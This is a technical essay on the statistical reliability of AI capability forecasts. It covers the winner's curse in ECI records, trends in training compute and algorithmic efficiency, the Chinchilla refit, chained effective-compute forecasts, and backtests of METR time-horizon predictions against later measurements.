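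The winner's curse changes the slope of a trend only if the bias changes over time. The bias may have grown, because ECI measurements at the frontier have become less certain. The 90% interval is 3.2 points wide for o3 (April 2025) and 5.9 points wide for GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026), which implies standard errors of about 1.0 and 1.8. If the record goes to the highest scorer of five equally capable AI models with independent errors, its score is on average 1.16 standard errors too high. That would be 1.1 points for o3 and 2.1 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The measured rise between them is 14.7 points, so about one point of it could be luck, which would make the measured growth about 7% too fast. The true effect is probably smaller, since the AI models share benchmarks and five are seldom equally capable.

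Epoch AI's revisions to its ECI scores provide a rough check on how much luck affects the records. The earlier table gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, two points ahead of GPT-5.2. The later table lowers Gemini 3 Pro to 153.1 and puts GPT-5.2 slightly ahead. Another record holder, o3-pro, fell by 1.2 points. But earlier record holders rose a little, and the average change for the seven records since o1-mini whose scores could change was only −0.1. This suggests that luck matters more for individual records than for the slope, although the two tables share many benchmark results, so the same luck could affect both.

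*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a method for calculating a valid interval for a selected winner. The method works however the candidates are related, and the correction is smaller when the winner is far ahead. For time horizons, METR's resamples could provide the information it needs about how the errors are related, because each resample uses the same tasks for every AI model. The method would correct for luck in the tasks and attempts, but not for a task suite that favors a whole generation of AI models.

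### Four ways to get more from the data

A *block bootstrap* resamples runs of consecutive dates, as White did, and works well with long histories. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025) tests 64 settings of a gold-trading strategy with 800 resamples in blocks of 20 trading days. A decade of prices contains about 125 such blocks, which is ample. The reported p-value of 0.000 covers only those 64 settings, so it doesn't rule out luck from earlier attempts.

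Resampling four six-month windows as blocks can produce only 35 different samples if order doesn't matter, and four of those consist of one window repeated four times. Shorter blocks would give more samples but would break up the dependence between errors that the method is meant to preserve. Capability data can't be divided into many blocks that are each longer than the period over which errors are related, as a block bootstrap requires.

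*Pooling* combines the results from several measures at each date. It can reduce noise specific to one benchmark, which makes a real difference between curves easier to see, but it does not add dates. Three measures over four windows give 12 results, and treating them as independent would put the smallest possible p-value at 1/4,096. Because results from the same date are dependent, the analyst must flip them together, which keeps the smallest possible p-value at 1/16. Pooling would help most with measures that react differently to the same AI model, but such measures are scarce among programming and mathematics benchmarks.

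*Simulation under constant growth* avoids the limit on p-values because the analyst can generate as many artificial histories as they want. Ho and colleagues used it to check their method for detecting accelerations. The method fits two lines to the frontier, joined at the best-fitting break date, and detects an acceleration if the second line is steeper than the first by more than a chosen factor. On simulated data with constant growth, its false-positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period observed.

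Given this result, an analyst who started with even odds of an acceleration should raise the probability to only 72% after an alarm, assuming a real acceleration always sets one off. At moderate noise, the method typically detected a real doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. Ho and colleagues recommend it as a monitoring tool whose alarms need further investigation. On the real data, it found a break in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just below their threshold of 2.

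An analyst could turn the alarm into an ordinary test by raising the threshold until only 5% of the constant-growth histories exceed it. The simulation would have to be realistic, however:

1. Generate all the AI models that might have set a record, in families that share a developer and training methods.
2. Let their true capabilities rise at a constant rate, and add measurement errors that related AI models share.
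3. Select the record holders in the same way as in the real data.
4. Run the entire search over start dates, curves and measures, and keep the most extreme result.

Ho and colleagues included less of this structure. They drew release dates evenly over the period and gave each AI model an independent, normally distributed error, though several statistical tests rejected the normal distribution for their real data. Errors shared by neighboring AI models would probably have caused more false alarms. The simulation in *TasteVal* also treats the misses as independent, so shared errors could make its p-values too small. Simulation can produce a p-value of 0.001 from 17 AI models because it relies on assumptions about noise as well as the data, and an analyst can hardly check those assumptions with so few records.

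*Bayesian shrinkage* moves an extreme estimate toward what seemed plausible before seeing the data. Suppose a forecaster's prior was that growth was as likely to slow as to speed up, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the logarithm of the ratio of the new growth rate to the old. That puts most of the probability between ratios of 0.55 and 1.8. If the data give a ratio of 1.95, with a standard error of 0.3 on the log scale (assumed here for illustration), the best estimate is 1.40, halfway between 1 and 1.95 on that scale. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, it would be 1.63.

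Shrinkage gives an estimate however short the series, and it can pull many specifications at once toward their common average, which reduces the exaggeration in the steepest one. Møllersen and Holsbø suggest something similar for record scores, using the spread of all the competitors' results to estimate how good the best one really is. That works when there are many competitors, but AI as a whole has only one history, and there is no agreed set of comparable technologies from which to take a prior for a change in its growth rate. The reanalysis in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* had this problem, since its estimate of when the horizon would become infinite hardly moved from the prior. Forecasters who use shrinkage should therefore publish the result under at least two priors, so that readers can see how much of it came from the data.

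## Auditing trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Training compute has a much longer record than time horizons or the ECI, so we can see how early extrapolations turned out. Published doubling times range from 3.4 months to more than two years, mostly because analysts chose different periods and AI models.

The 3.4-month doubling time comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems since 1952 and fitted three separate trends. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* extended the series to May 2024, and its *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the newest figure, from November 2026.

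| Estimate | Period | AI models | Which ones count | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2012–2017 | 15 | Well known, heavy users of compute for their time, documented well enough for an estimate | 3.4 (no interval) |
| 2022, before deep learning | 1952–2010 | 19 | Milestone systems | 21.3 (95%: 17.0–29.3) |
| 2022, regular scale | 2010–2022 | 72 | Milestone systems without the largest ones | 5.7 (95%: 4.3–9.0) |
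| 2022, large scale | 2015–2022 | 16 | Systems far above others of their time | 9.9 (95%: 7.7–17.1) |
| 2024 | 2010–2024 | 333 | Notable AI models | 5.9 (90%: 5.5–6.4) |
| 2026 | Since 2020 | 42 in an earlier version | Language models in the top five by compute | 5.2 (90%: 4.6–6.0) |

The figures in the last two rows are converted from growth rates of 4.1 and 5 times a year. The interval for the newest estimate comes from Epoch AI's summary of its findings. The count of 42 comes from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, which put growth at 4.8 times a year.

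### How the first extrapolation turned out

If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, the largest training run would have grown about 550-fold between AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of October 2017, and GPT-3 in May 2020. Sevilla and colleagues cite a calculation by Lyzhov that GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. By the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the trend implied growth of more than 500,000-fold since AlphaGo Zero. By Epoch AI's compute estimates, the actual growth was about 100-fold.

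OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would continue, but that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon. It also said absolute limits were far away, since the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware and the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars. But at 3.4 months per doubling, $5 million becomes $1 trillion in five years. Cheaper chips would have delayed this only slightly.

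Data snooping does not explain why OpenAI's compute trend failed as a forecast. The slope did not depend on AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's figures give a doubling time of about 3.5 months from AlexNet in 2012 to Google's translation system in 2016. Sevilla and colleagues got 3.7 months when they fitted one trend to 31 systems from the same period. An auditor in 2018 would probably have judged the trend robust. It described those five years well, but growth then slowed.

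Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Language models later followed a similar path. Their training compute grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but by only about 5 a year among the ten largest after mid-2020, by which time language models had caught up with the largest systems of other kinds. A fast trend that starts from a low base may therefore be a temporary catch-up phase.

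### Notable systems, eras and outliers

For their 2022 data set, Sevilla and colleagues required that a system learn from data, have reported experimental results and advance the state of the art. The system also had to be notable, for example by having 1,000 citations or historical importance. These criteria are hard to apply to new work, so the researchers chose systems from 2020 onward by judgment. The inclusion rule therefore changes near the end of the series, where the choice of systems most affects a forecast.

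The definition of a frontier AI model matters more. In 2022 it meant a system whose training compute was more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average of its time, on a log scale. Epoch AI later switched to the ten largest training runs up to each date. On the same data from 2010 to May 2024, the old definition gives growth of 3.7 times a year and the new one 5.3, which is a sixfold difference after five years. Epoch AI found that the new result hardly changes with any cutoff from 5 to 20, but that check would not have revealed how much the growth rate depends on which definition is used.

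By contrast, the start date chosen for the deep learning era makes almost no difference to the estimated doubling time of training compute. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 to the more common 2012, and the doubling time is 5.6 months with one and 5.7 with the other. Splitting the period at the end of 2017 matters more. With all systems included, the doubling time is 3.7 months before the split and 4.5 months after it, but 5.7 months for the whole period. Growth is slower over the whole period than in either part because the two fitted lines do not meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ operations, and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentieth of that. Fitting the parts separately leaves this drop out of both growth rates.

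Sevilla and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a second trend of very large, expensive systems that began with AlphaGo in 2015. They picked these systems by looking at the chart and then set the 0.76 threshold to reproduce their choice. This is data snooping, although they disclosed it, acknowledged other interpretations and tried two other thresholds. Across the thresholds, the doubling time for large-scale systems stayed between 10 and 12 months.

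GPT-4 came out a year later and can be used to test the two trends. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations, the large-scale trend gives about 3 × 10²⁴ by March 2023, and the faster regular-scale trend gives 2 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. This is only one model, but it supports the researchers' suspicion that the apparent slowdown among the largest systems was noise.

Epoch AI's later estimate also depends heavily on whether it includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI leaves out both systems, which spent most of their compute on simulated games, as untypical of modern AI. Including them lowers the estimated growth in frontier training compute after 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year, because they raise the starting point. Excluding them is reasonable, but the case for treating such systems as a separate category has weakened, since reinforcement learning has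 become a large part of how developers train language models.

### Estimating compute that nobody published

OpenAI counted the operations when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise, it estimated them from the chips used and the training time, assuming the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. The two methods agree within 8% for AlexNet but differ by about 40% for an early program that searched for neural network designs. The estimate for the 2016 translation system was rougher, because its production version had used between 10 and 100 times the compute of the published experiment. OpenAI multiplied the experiment's compute by the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32.

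OpenAI aimed to estimate training compute within a factor of two or three. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for such errors by multiplying every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 in each resample. Independent errors of this size barely affect a trend that spans many factors of ten. An error shared by all recent systems is more serious, and it is plausible because developers now disclose less. If estimates are right for 2020 but half the true value in 2025, a measured growth rate of 5 times a year corresponds to a true rate of about 5.7 times a year.

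The maximum is also uncertain because Epoch AI's data set covers only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch can estimate. A large secret run would be missing from it.

### Ninety specifications for algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Nobody can observe this gain directly, so researchers infer it from how the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls over time. The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a *scaling law*, a formula that links an AI model's size and training data to its *loss*, its average error in predicting the next word fragment:

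L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of word fragments in the training data, and E is the loss that would remain at unlimited scale. Ho and colleagues let the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with publication date, so a newer AI model is predicted to have a lower loss for the same actual N and D. They measure algorithmic progress by the rate of that growth.

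They had usable data on 231 AI models from 2012 to 2023 and kept at most three per paper. They combined 15 versions of the formula with six strengths of regularization, which makes 90 specifications, and gave each a leave-one-out score. These are the average squared errors on the omitted AI models:

| Specification | Error |
|---|---|
| Best-scoring | 0.0485 |
| The one they chose | 0.0486 |
| No algorithmic progress | 0.063 or more |
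| Total compute only, in place of N and D | 0.72 or more |

The scores are enough to rule out bad specifications but not to rank the good ones. Ho and colleagues chose the runner-up because it has two fewer parameters and yields a single rate of progress. Excluding the compute-only formula was important because that formula implies that efficiency doubles every one to five months. It treats a tiny AI model trained on a vast amount of text as equal to a balanced one with the same total compute.

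The chosen specification gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Pooling the ten best specifications gives 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The pooled interval is the better one to quote because it includes some of the uncertainty about which specification is right. It corresponds to yearly growth of between 1.6-fold and 256-fold. The scores may still overstate how well the formulas predict, because when one AI model is left out, up to two others from the same paper stay in the data.

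### Why later estimates disagree

In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer had equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and could bias the estimate in either direction. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. Ho calls this potentially devastating.

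Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual innovations by removing them one at a time from a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. They measured how much more compute the model needed after each removal. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. The measured improvement was 7.9-fold, because the innovations overlap.

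They also found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. This undermines the idea of a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a new design's advantage over an old one is proportional to compute to the power 0.2, and compute budgets grow fivefold a year. Efficiency measured against the old design then improves by a factor of 5^0.2, or about 1.38, each year, even if nobody invents anything else. Efficiency measured against another transformer with the same advantage does not improve.

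When the results are extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, two such scale-dependent changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between parameters and data, account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Anson Ho notes that the conclusions concern 10²³ operations, while the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ and those on LSTMs less than 10¹⁷. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

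Other work points to faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers AI models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line to the training runs that reached that level with the least compute. The median slope is a 16-fold gain a year, while a weighted average from the same data, with weights chosen by judgment, is about 60-fold. The paper's overall estimate for the next year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

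Estimates from one data set behind the ECI show a similar spread. In their 2025 benchmark paper, Ho and colleagues assumed that new methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Their main method estimated that efficiency improved about 6-fold a year, while an ordinary regression gave 20-fold and direct comparisons of AI models gave about 10-fold. Such comparisons can be very inaccurate when they use only two data points. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute, which extrapolates to a 244-million-fold gain per year.

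The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The MIRI figure measures how fast others can cheaply repeat frontier results, including by training small AI models on the output of large ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running AI models rather than training them, and finds gains of about 3-fold a year among open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Averaging these numbers would wrongly treat them as repeated measurements of one quantity.

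Anson Ho's best guess is now 10-fold a year, including training after the initial phase, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. An interval that wide seems right, given that estimates range from 1.1 to 300.

### Refitting the Chinchilla law

The scaling law above comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who used it to design a model called Chinchilla. The law replaced an earlier one by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that attributes the errors in Kaplan's law to small test models, an incomplete parameter count, and a fixed warm-up period in training. All three had the largest effect at small scale, and the error grew when developers extrapolated the law to large models.

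In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the replacement formula to about 240 data points read off a chart in the DeepMind paper. The published coefficients fit these points poorly, and the published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the original researchers later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early.

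The two sets of coefficients give these results, with the ratios calculated from the rounded published values:

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss at unlimited scale | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Best number of word fragments per parameter, at Chinchilla's budget | 93 | 18 |
| The same at 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 178 | 16 |

The original and refitted formulas give nearly the same result for an AI model that DeepMind had already trained. But the ratios of training tokens to parameters that they recommend differ fivefold at that model's compute budget, and elevenfold at the scale of Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary. DeepMind's other two methods had given roughly the ratio it used for the model, about 20 tokens per parameter, so the refit also removed an inconsistency within the original paper.

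This was a numerical mistake, but legitimate choices matter too. *(Mis)fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and ran its own fits. It found that the equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change the conclusion, including the best ratio of data to parameters. Forty-five of the papers fitted a power law, and most left out details needed to reproduce the result. A specification curve for a scaling law would need those details.

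### How errors multiply in a chained forecast

Many forecasts chain these estimates together. They multiply compute growth by efficiency growth to get *effective compute*, then convert that into capability. For example, the notes in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) collect both growth rates as inputs for an update of the *AI 2027* forecast. If capability is measured by the ECI, the chain is

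ECI gain = k × years × (log₁₀ of compute growth + log₁₀ of efficiency growth)

where k is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in effective compute. The calculation below looks three years ahead. It uses Epoch AI's interval for compute and Anson Ho's for efficiency. The values of k are assumptions, with a middle value close to what recent growth of 14 points a year implies.

| | Low | Middle | High |
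|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth per year | 4× | 5× | 6× |
| Efficiency growth per year | 2× | 10× | 50× |
| Growth in effective compute over three years | 512× | 125,000× | 27,000,000× |
| ECI points per tenfold increase (k) | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| ECI gain | 16 | 41 | 74 |

The three inputs are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges. If we treat each range as an 80% interval and assume the errors are independent, the combined 80% interval for the gain is about 21 to 61 points, or 1.5 to 4.5 years of progress at the recent pace. Knowing compute growth exactly would hardly narrow this interval, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from efficiency and k.

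However, the errors may not be independent. A forecaster who estimates k from the same history will choose a low k if the efficiency estimate is high, because the two together must reproduce 14 points a year. As long as every trend continues, the errors then cancel, and the chain adds nothing beyond a straight line through the ECI.

The chain becomes useful when one input changes, but errors in its inputs then affect the forecast again. Suppose compute growth falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year. With k fitted to the past, ECI growth drops from 14 points a year to 9.8 if efficiency grows twofold a year, and to 12.2 if it grows 50-fold. The predicted effect of a compute slowdown therefore depends on the uncertain efficiency rate.

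Even this assumes that efficiency would keep growing at its old pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that multiplying compute by efficiency is wrong if new algorithms help mainly at large scale. In the extreme case, a sudden improvement in algorithms helps little until developers have enough compute to use it. A slowdown in compute would then reduce both factors.

### Forecasting compute from its inputs

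Compute growth has the narrowest interval in the chain, and forecasters can check it against chip sales and data center construction, both of which outsiders can track. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity that will exist in two years is already under construction.

Such information can predict changes that no fitted curve would. According to posts reprinted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI expects no data center much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to have about 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028. Construction plans can be delayed, but the forecast does not depend on a choice of start date.

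Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. It expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, unless developers added chips faster.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power sold each quarter has risen 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers can increase their compute faster than supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share doubled every year, OpenAI would have the whole supply in about three years. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*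 (2025) forecast that growth would slow by around 2029 because of limits on investment or chip production.

Counting chips does not show how developers use them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on compute is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but that money pays for research and serving customers as well as training. The split can change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training with a smaller model. Even an accurate forecast of OpenAI's chips would have led to an overestimate of training compute if the forecaster had converted one into the other.

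## Testing forecasts on data that came later

The surest way to test a forecast is to wait for its target date. A backtest is quicker, but it works only if it excludes any information the forecaster could not have had at the time.

### Rebuilding the past

An honest backtest has four steps:

1. Choose a series of past cutoff dates and restore the data as they stood on each one.
2. Fix the whole rule: the measure, which AI models count, how far back the fit goes, the curve, and how far ahead to forecast.
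3. Fit the curve at the first cutoff, record the forecast, move to the next cutoff and repeat.
4. Compare each forecast with what happened and with the forecast of a simple rival, such as a random walk with drift.

Epoch AI rolled forward in much this way when it compared eight curves. Restoring the data as they stood at the cutoff takes more than dropping AI models released later. According to the update log on METR's time horizons page, METR added Gemini 3 Pro on 3 February 2026, though Google had released it in November, so a backtest from 1 January 2026 has to leave it out. Old values also change. GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes when METR changed its tasks, so a backtest from 2025 that uses the lower figure starts from a steeper trend than the data available in 2025 showed.

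The comparison with the rival can be a single number:

skill = 1 − (typical error of the method / typical error of the rival)

If a method typically misses by 0.6 doublings and the random walk by 0.8, the method's skill is 0.25. Negative skill means the random walk did better.

Even when a backtest uses exactly the data available at the cutoff, today's analyst chooses the rule with hindsight. For example, a rule that fits only the last two years of data will do well in a backtest of time horizons from 2025, but it would have done badly on training compute after 2017. To reduce this bias, analysts can test rules published before the cutoff or try a rule on a series they have not studied. They can also include every rule they considered in a test such as White's Reality Check.

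### What other technologies teach

Many other technologies have longer records than AI. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected data on the costs and production of 62 technologies. For each past date, they fitted six formulas to the data up to then and compared the predicted costs with later ones, a procedure called hindcasting. Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, was the most accurate. A general form of Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, was almost as accurate.

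The two laws are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially. AI forecasters have the same difficulty with training compute. While compute grows steadily, forecasts based on compute and forecasts based on the date are nearly the same, so a backtest from such a period can't show which would stay accurate if compute growth slowed.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large the errors should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. In each period it changes by an average amount plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. A forecaster who estimates the average from m past periods and looks τ periods ahead makes two errors. The shocks along the way add up, which contributes τσ² to the variance. The estimated average is also off, with variance σ²/m, and the forecast multiplies that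 error by τ. Together they give

variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The formula also applies to time horizons, measured in doublings per half-year. If σ is 0.5 doublings (assumed for illustration) and the forecaster has six years of data, m is 12. For a forecast three years ahead, τ is 6 and the variance is 0.25 × (6 + 36/12), or 2.25, so the standard deviation is 1.5 doublings. A 95% range extends about 2.2 standard deviations to either side, which is 3.3 doublings, or a factor of ten. With only two years of data, m is 4 and the range extends to a factor of about 70, so dropping old data to catch a recent change of pace makes the forecast much less certain.

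The prediction interval around a straight line was much narrower, a factor of 3.6 at the same distance. It assumes that AI models scatter around a fixed line, so a surprise this year doesn't help predict next year's results, whereas in a random walk every surprise permanently shifts the values that follow. Farmer and Lafond tested the random-walk assumption on 53 technologies, and their formula described the hindcast errors well once they allowed for correlation between successive shocks. The same test on AI would have very little statistical power because there is only one AI frontier.

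M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, found that adding market data to a trend's own history did not improve their forecasts. They studied 204 capabilities of electronic components, using 1.74 million product records from two distributors. They set each year's frontier at the 99th percentile of products, or kept the previous frontier if that was higher, which makes it less sensitive to a single outlier than a simple maximum. They then predicted whether the frontier would advance by more than about 26%. One set of forecasts used four measures of the frontier's own history, and the other added 20 measures of the surrounding market, such as the mix of products and competition among manufacturers.

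This is a good reason to keep the frontier's own history as the baseline for judging other forecasts. Outside information may still be useful, because the 20 measures did not include prices, quantities sold or anything as direct as a half-built data center.

M'Hamdi and Jeong also found that progress came in steps. In the 29 capabilities they studied most closely, 78% of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the gain on average, though selecting windows this way inflates that figure. Still, a short test of AI forecasts can easily favor an accelerating curve if the test period includes a jump, or a flat curve if it starts just after one.

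Hindsight also affects which technologies are in their data. A capability was included only if it had changed by a factor of at least 1.4 over the record, so technologies that stagnated are missing. AI forecasters who test their methods on well-known benchmarks make a similar selection, because many of those benchmarks became well known when AI models started to do well on them.

### Backtests on AI benchmarks

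In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Some predict the score directly from release date or training compute. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as an Elo rating based on people's votes between two answers, and then convert it into a score. After testing them on 38 AI models from a public leaderboard, they chose the method that uses release date to predict an Elo rating and then converts the rating into a score.

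"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, would score at the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It forecast 87% for the best agents and 54% for simple ones, and warned that both figures might be too low because the method ignored the gains from letting AI models compute for longer before answering. The forecast for the best agents turned out slightly too high, since the top published scores at the turn of the year were a little above 80%. The backtest gave limited protection against such errors because it used a leaderboard that consisted mostly of questions to answer rather than tasks for agents.

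Ho and colleagues backtested the capability scale behind the ECI from a single date, the start of September 2024. They extended the frontier trend from that date, and the forecast was slightly too low over the following year. They deliberately chose the least favorable date, when reasoning models were just arriving, and every AI model that later raised the frontier in the test was a reasoning model. Testing from the least favorable date is more informative than testing from a favorable one, but measuring the typical error would require many cutoffs.

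Their published scores allow a stricter test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024. If the frontier had kept rising from there at 0.352 units a year, their estimated rate for the period before April 2024, it would have reached 2.2 by August 2025. GPT-5 scored 2.65 that month. The difference equals about ten months of progress at their long-run rate of 0.55 units a year.

In 2025, Ho and colleagues also forecast that the frontier would rise by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), reaching about 4.4 by October 2028. So far it has risen faster. On the public index, 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 points a year, which implies a rise from GPT-5's 150 to about 166 by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the 170 implied by the upper end of the interval.

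They translate the 2028 forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks, using this formula for the horizon in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

At a capability C of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 weeks of 40 working hours. The published figure of 17 weeks is closer to the first, so it seems to mean weeks of round-the-clock time. A reader who takes it to mean working weeks will be wrong by a factor of four, or two doublings, when scoring the forecast.

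### METR's March 2025 trend against later measurements

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that AI models' time horizon was doubling every seven months, but they also saw hints that it had doubled every three or four months since 2024. The table extends all three trends from the longest time horizon at that point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, and compares them with METR's later measurements. The table's figures are in hours.

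| Measurement | Seven months | Four months | Three months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 13.6 | 12.0 (7.2 without public tasks) |
| METR's update, November 2026 | 7.8 | 36 | 121 | About a working week (40) |

The seven-month trend's predictions were too low by a factor of two after nine months and by a factor of about five after 21 months. In the random-walk example with twelve half-years of data, the 95% range also reaches a factor of five after 21 months. By that standard, the 21-month error was about as large as a forecaster should have considered plausible.

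The four-month trend did very well, but choosing it now for that reason would be the leak described above. In March 2025 it depended on a handful of AI models, and the three-month trend from much the same data would have been three times too high by November 2026. The evidence for an acceleration was weak, but that did not make the old trend correct. A forecaster who corrected for data snooping should have been left with a wide range that included both the old rate and the faster one.

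The last row of the table comes from the newer, harder suite of Kinniment and colleagues. On that suite, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. This agrees with the four-month trend and supports fast growth, to the extent that the suite's estimated human times are reliable.

### Forecasts that people made in advance

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and slightly fewer than two doublings a year would have taken the record to a little under 20. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40.

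Five weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. If the forecast's percentiles came from a bell curve on a log scale, they imply about a 1% chance of that.

METR's November figure of about a week is near the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, so the January median was too low, but the outcome was within the range Cotra had thought plausible. The March guess now looks too high. Besides the 12-hour record, Cotra had evidence that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. But that record fell to 7.2 hours without the public tasks, so it was a weak basis for raising the forecast fourfold.

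Strictly speaking, nobody can settle either forecast. Cotra meant tasks like those in METR's older suite, on which METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR (2026) had already reached this limit in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's ability. The results were consistent with an advance roughly on trend, but also with a larger one.

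In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Todd had made some of these forecasts as a member of LEAP, a panel that puts the same questions about AI to experts, the public and *superforecasters*, who have excellent records of predicting world events.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
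| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
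| Year in which AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median in a survey of AI researchers) | 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Two of Todd's five formal forecasts were clearly wrong, and both underestimated the pace of progress. Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now were right.

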